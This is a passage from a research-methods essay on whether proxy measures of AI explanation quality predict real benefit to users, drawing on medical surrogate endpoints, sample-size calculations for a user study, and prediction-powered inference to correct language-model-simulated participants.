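Medicine has long used proxies called surrogate endpoints. A surrogate endpoint is a measurement, such as blood pressure, that stands in for an outcome patients care about, such as a stroke, usually because it is faster or cheaper to obtain.

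The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began in 1987, tested drugs that suppress extra heartbeats in people who had survived a heart attack, in the hope that fewer extra beats would mean fewer sudden deaths. According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, 755 patients took one of two drugs and 743 took a placebo. The drugs did suppress the extra beats, according to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*. But the trial ended early, after an average of ten months, because patients on the drugs had 2.5 times the risk of death.

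Statisticians call it the surrogate paradox when a treatment improves a surrogate measure but harms the outcome it stands in for. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (Hsiao, Tian and Parast, 2025) also describes a milder failure, in which American regulators approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab because it reduced plaque in the brain, but later results showed no effect on how patients fared.

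In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed conditions for a valid surrogate. His aim, as *Informed decision‐making* explains, was that a test for an effect on the surrogate should also be a valid test for an effect on the outcome. If S is the surrogate, T the outcome and Z the treatment group, the main condition is:

P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

A surrogate must predict the patient's outcome, and also knowing which treatment the patient received must not improve that prediction. A treatment's effect on the surrogate must also change the average outcome.

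For explanations, S could be how well a person predicts the agent, T the quality of their decisions, and Z whether they saw the explanation. The main condition fails if the explanation also affects decisions in another way, such as by making the agent more persuasive. Suppose an agent is right 80 per cent of the time. Without explanations, people follow 90 per cent of its right answers and correct 50 per cent of its wrong ones, so they are right 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 82 per cent of the time. With explanations, they predict the agent better but also trust it more. They now follow 92 per cent of its right answers and correct only 30 per cent of its wrong ones, so their accuracy falls to 79.6 per cent, but researchers who measured only prediction would conclude that the explanations had worked.

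Meeting Prentice's conditions does not guarantee that improving the surrogate will improve the outcome. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* points out that the conditions ignore common causes of the surrogate and the outcome. Experience could be one such cause. Experienced designers may both predict a level-design agent better and build better levels, even if teaching someone to predict the agent wouldn't improve their levels.

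Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, therefore ask for two kinds of evidence. Patients with better surrogate values should have better outcomes, and treatments that improve the surrogate more should improve the outcome more. The second kind of evidence requires many trials and is often weak. In a review of cancer trials that Manyara and colleagues cite, the correlation between treatment effects on the surrogate and on survival was 0.7 or less for 52 per cent of surrogates, and reached 0.85 for only 23 per cent.

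### Testing a proxy for explanations

The equivalent test for explanations is whether differences in the proxy predict differences in user benefit across many methods and tasks. For each combination j of a method and a task, researchers would measure two gains over no explanation and fit a line:

gain for users in j = a + b × gain on the proxy in j + error

A proxy is useful if b is clearly positive and the errors are small. The fitted line also gives the smallest gain on the proxy from which one can confidently predict a benefit, which medical statisticians call the surrogate threshold effect.

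Chen and colleagues' SimEvals results allow a rough version of this test. They include eight comparisons of an explanation with no explanation, across three tasks, and each gives the gain for the trained observer and the gain for people. The two gains correlate at 0.91. In the five comparisons where the observer gained more than 8 percentage points, people gained at least 7. In the other three, the observer gained at most 5 points, while people gained 5 points in one and lost 3 and 7 points in the other two. A straight line fitted to the eight comparisons gives a threshold of about 23 points for the observer. Even that is probably too low, because several comparisons share the same control group. The results also measure people's benefit only as accuracy on the test questions, so they can't show whether decisions would improve.

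Automatic scores that use no observer have done worse. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) found that such scores correlated poorly with how well people and an AI classified images together. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) compared seven common metrics, such as the number of changed features, with 167 people's ratings of 85 counterfactual explanations, which show how an input would have to change to alter the model's answer. The correlations were generally weak and differed between datasets, and combining metrics did not reliably help. With 25 to 30 explanations per dataset, the study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.5 or more. It also measured people's opinions of the explanations, not whether the explanations helped them.

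The relationship between an explanation's correctness and its usefulness may not be linear either. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 200 people predict how a simulated AI would classify charts of values over time. Highlights were meant to show which part of each chart the AI had used, and the researchers varied how much they overlapped with the correct part. Participants were less accurate with 70 per cent overlap than with 100, but no less accurate with 55 per cent than with 70. The comparison between 85 and 100 per cent was inconclusive. Raising a method's correctness from 55 to 70 per cent would therefore improve its score but, as far as this experiment shows, would not help users.

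A single live study that finds no benefit is not enough to reject a proxy. *Evaluating the basis for use of advanced stage as a surrogate endpoint* reports simulations of cancer-screening trials with a valid surrogate. The trials detected an effect on the surrogate 76 per cent of the time but an effect on deaths only 37 per cent of the time. Similarly, a small study could easily detect better predictions and miss a real improvement in decisions.

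### When to test on people early

Researchers sometimes need a live study before they have finished refining their offline tests. The clearest case is when the log contains no explanations of the kind being tested, as with both Morai Maker logs.

A new agent or a new group of users also calls for a live study, because a proxy that worked before may stop working. Manyara and colleagues give the example of progression-free survival, the time until a cancer grows or the patient dies. How well it predicts a treatment's effect on overall survival varies with the type of cancer, its stage and the treatment. Hsiao and colleagues propose a way to measure this risk when an earlier study recorded both the proxy and the outcome but a new one recorded only the proxy. They generate many relationships between the two that differ somewhat from the one in the earlier study, then calculate how often the new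 treatment would be harmful if those relationships held. *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience* (Hsiao and Parast, 2026) extends the method to several earlier studies. Researchers could do the same for explanations, but they would first need a study that measured both the proxy and the benefit to users.

When the stakes are high, a mistake about the proxy does more harm, but live experiments are also riskier. It therefore makes sense to start with real professionals working on old cases, where a bad decision harms nobody. For example, doctors could judge past scans with and without explanations. If that goes well, a supervised trial can follow.

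Finally, a live study is needed when two candidates have similar scores, because a gap of 2 points between trained observers is far too small to predict which explanation people will use better. But live studies also need many participants to detect small differences, so if one candidate is much simpler or cheaper, choosing it without a study may be reasonable.

### A minimal study

The smallest useful study tests whether people can use the explanation to predict what the agent will do. For Morai Maker, participants could see unfinished levels from the log and choose the agent's next addition from four options. Only one group would also see the level most responsible for the agent's previous action. The recorded sessions provide the questions and the right answers, so nobody has to build a level.

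Suppose people without explanations are right 60 per cent of the time, and the researchers want to detect a rise to 70 per cent. They accept a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real improvement (80 per cent power). The number of independent answers per group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

With p₁ = 0.6 and p₂ = 0.7, this gives about 355, give or take a few depending on the version of the formula.

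Answers from the same person are not independent, because some people are better at the task than others. The intraclass correlation measures how alike one person's answers are, from 0 for no more alike than strangers' answers to 1 for identical. If each person gives m answers and the intraclass correlation is r, the number of people per group is:

people = n × [1 + (m − 1) × r] ÷ m

With 15 answers per person and r = 0.1, this is 355 × 2.4 ÷ 15, or about 57 people. Doubling the answers to 30 per person would reduce it only to 47, and no number of answers could bring it below 36.

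An intraclass correlation of 0.1 may be too low. Baer and colleagues found that only some participants predicted well above chance, even when the explanations were fully correct. Suppose people who understand the agent are right 90 per cent of the time and everyone else is right 50 per cent of the time. If the explanation raises the share who understand from a quarter to a half, the averages are again 60 and 70 per cent, but the study needs about 75 people per group. A small pilot can give a rough estimate of how much people differ.

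A third group could see the most similar training level, to test whether the record of weight changes adds anything. If that group reached 65 per cent and the group shown the most responsible level reached 70, detecting the difference would take about 220 people per group.

Baer and colleagues' procedure is a good template. Participants passed a comprehension check, answered 20 practice questions with feedback and then answered 20 test questions without it. The researchers registered their hypotheses, sample size and analysis in advance. A study of Morai Maker should also draw each person's questions at random from a large pool. If everyone answered the same 15, the result might depend on those 15 levels, even with many participants.

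### What to measure

Gyevnar and Towers recommend measuring observable outcomes in addition to participants' opinions. They divide these outcomes into measures for finding faults in an agent and measures for working with one.

To test whether participants understand an agent, researchers can ask them to name its next action, overall goal or next sub-goal. Researchers can also ask what would have to change for the agent to act differently, such as which block a designer should remove to stop it from filling a gap. Goal questions suit long tasks better than next-action questions, but they require several agents trained for different goals. Sub-goals have no agreed definition, so researchers have to label them by hand.

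Gyevnar and Towers suggest measuring teamwork by the score on the task, the number of conflicts between partners and the time taken. In Morai Maker, a conflict might be an addition that the designer deletes and the agent proposes again. Time is easy to record but noisy, and people may decide faster only because they are being careless.

Next-action prediction is the best main outcome for the minimal study, because the log already contains the answers. In a study of joint results, independent judges should rate the finished levels without knowing which designers saw explanations. The study should also report separately how often designers keep good additions and how often they remove bad ones.

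Gyevnar and Towers advise including a group that gets no explanations. They suggest that this group could instead read a plain description of the agent's next action, which would show whether an explanation does more than tell people what the agent will do. This control suits a teamwork study but not a prediction test, where the description would reveal the answer.

Asking participants how they think the agent works is also useful, because some of Baer and colleagues' participants predicted the AI accurately but described the wrong pattern. Ratings can't replace either measure, because in the same study they correlated with accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct.

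### Correcting simulated answers with human ones

Language models can produce thousands of simulated answers for the cost of a few human ones, but those answers may be misleading. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison with 156 published experiments. Language models reproduced up to 81 per cent of the main effects, but they also produced significant results for up to 83 per cent of the effects that had not been significant in people. A researcher who tested explanations only on simulated people could easily approve one that does not help real users.

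Prediction-powered inference uses a small human sample to correct a large simulated one. For an average, such as the share of correct predictions, the estimate is:

estimate = (1/n) Σ Yᵢ − λ [ (1/n) Σ f(Xᵢ) − (1/N) Σ f(X̃ⱼ) ]

The n human answers are Yᵢ, and the simulated answers for the same people and questions are f(Xᵢ). Another N simulated answers, f(X̃ⱼ), have no human counterparts. The weight λ determines how much the simulated answers count.

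Suppose people answer 200 questions and get 62 per cent right. The simulated participants get 78 per cent right on those questions and 80 per cent on 5,000 others, so the 200 seem slightly harder than the rest. With λ = 1, the estimate is 62 − (78 − 80) = 64 per cent. The simulated participants scored 16 points higher than people on the same questions, but this doesn't bias the estimate because it affects both terms in the brackets.

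The method has several conditions:

- The human and simulated cases must come from the same population, or researchers must know how to reweight them.
- The language model must not have trained on either set of cases.
- The human sample must be large enough to estimate the correction reliably.
- The standard version requires independent answers.

To estimate the effect of an explanation, researchers also need human answers with and without it. They can then correct the average for each condition and subtract one from the other.

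The last condition in the list fails when each person answers 15 questions. *Cluster-Robust Prediction-Powered Inference* (Broska and Howes, 2026) reports that when this condition failed in data on politicians' appearances in television news, the standard method's 95 per cent intervals contained the true value less than 60 per cent of the time. The paper's version adds up the errors within each cluster, here a person, before calculating the uncertainty. It allows any dependence among one person's answers but requires different people to be independent.

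The savings in human answers have so far been small. In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025) simulated answers to questions about diet, politics and the economy, then corrected them with 100 human answers. The simulation methods had average errors of 35 to 86 per cent before correction, and about 3 to 5 per cent after correction with the best choice of λ. But the correction improved precision by no more than collecting 14 per cent more human answers would have, and setting λ = 1 made the estimates less precise than using the human answers alone. Krsteski and colleagues also found that it was better to use most of the human answers for the correction than for training the model.

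*Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues, 2026) tested simulated participants on two vaccination trials, in Sweden and Ghana. In Sweden, a payment raised vaccination by 4.7 percentage points. Models trained on related trials and surveys estimated the effect at anywhere from −5 to 45 points. Models trained on a pilot sample from the trial itself matched the vaccination rates in most groups, but they also reproduced the pilot's errors, estimating the effect of the payment at 1.6 to 2.8 points, close to the pilot's own figure of 1.6. Simulated users may therefore behave much like real ones and still give a wrong estimate of what an explanation would change.

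As a supplement to human data, the Swedish simulations were worth up to 15 per cent more participants. Batistoni and colleagues found that this gain depended almost entirely on the correlation ρ between predicted and actual outcomes, after accounting for what the analysis already used:

gain in effective sample size = 1 ÷ (1 − [N ÷ (N + n)] × ρ²)

Even with unlimited simulated answers, halving the number of people would require a correlation of about 0.71, but the best models reached only 0.39. A simple regression on four questions about vaccines did about as well as those models. In the minimal study above, a gain of 15 per cent would reduce each group from 57 people to about 50, which is probably too small a saving to justify the extra work. The method makes more sense for large studies with expensive participants.

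How researchers spread the human answers across participants can matter more. In the Ghanaian trial, where people in the same village behaved alike, measuring a few people in many villages instead of everyone in a few would have reduced the standard error by 31 to 41 per cent. An explanation study can get a similar benefit by recruiting more people and asking each fewer questions.

### What to record for later replays

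A live study or a working product can also produce a log that answers later questions. That requires recording several things from the start, because most of them are impossible to reconstruct afterwards:

- **Random assignment.** Chance should decide whether an explanation appears, at least for a small share of users. If an explanation on turn three could affect turn seven, it is better to randomise whole sessions.
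- **Propensities.** The log should contain the probability of each option at the moment of choice, including the options that did not appear, so that analysts can weight the results correctly.
- **The explanation shown.** This means the exact text or image, along with the state of the task and the versions of the agent and the explanation method.
- **Whether the user opened it, and for how long.** Analysts should still compare users by what chance assigned them, not by what they opened.
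- **Later reversals.** Each change needs a time and an author, so that analysts can tell a designer who restores a block from an agent that adds it again. A one-click question could separate mistakes from changes of plan.
- **Who took part and how the session ended.** An anonymous code for each user lets analysts account for repeated answers, and a record of abandoned sessions shows whether explanations drive people away.

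Independent judges should also rate a random sample of the agent's actions. Without those ratings, researchers can tell from a log that an explanation made designers keep more Goombas, but not whether those Goombas were worth keeping.
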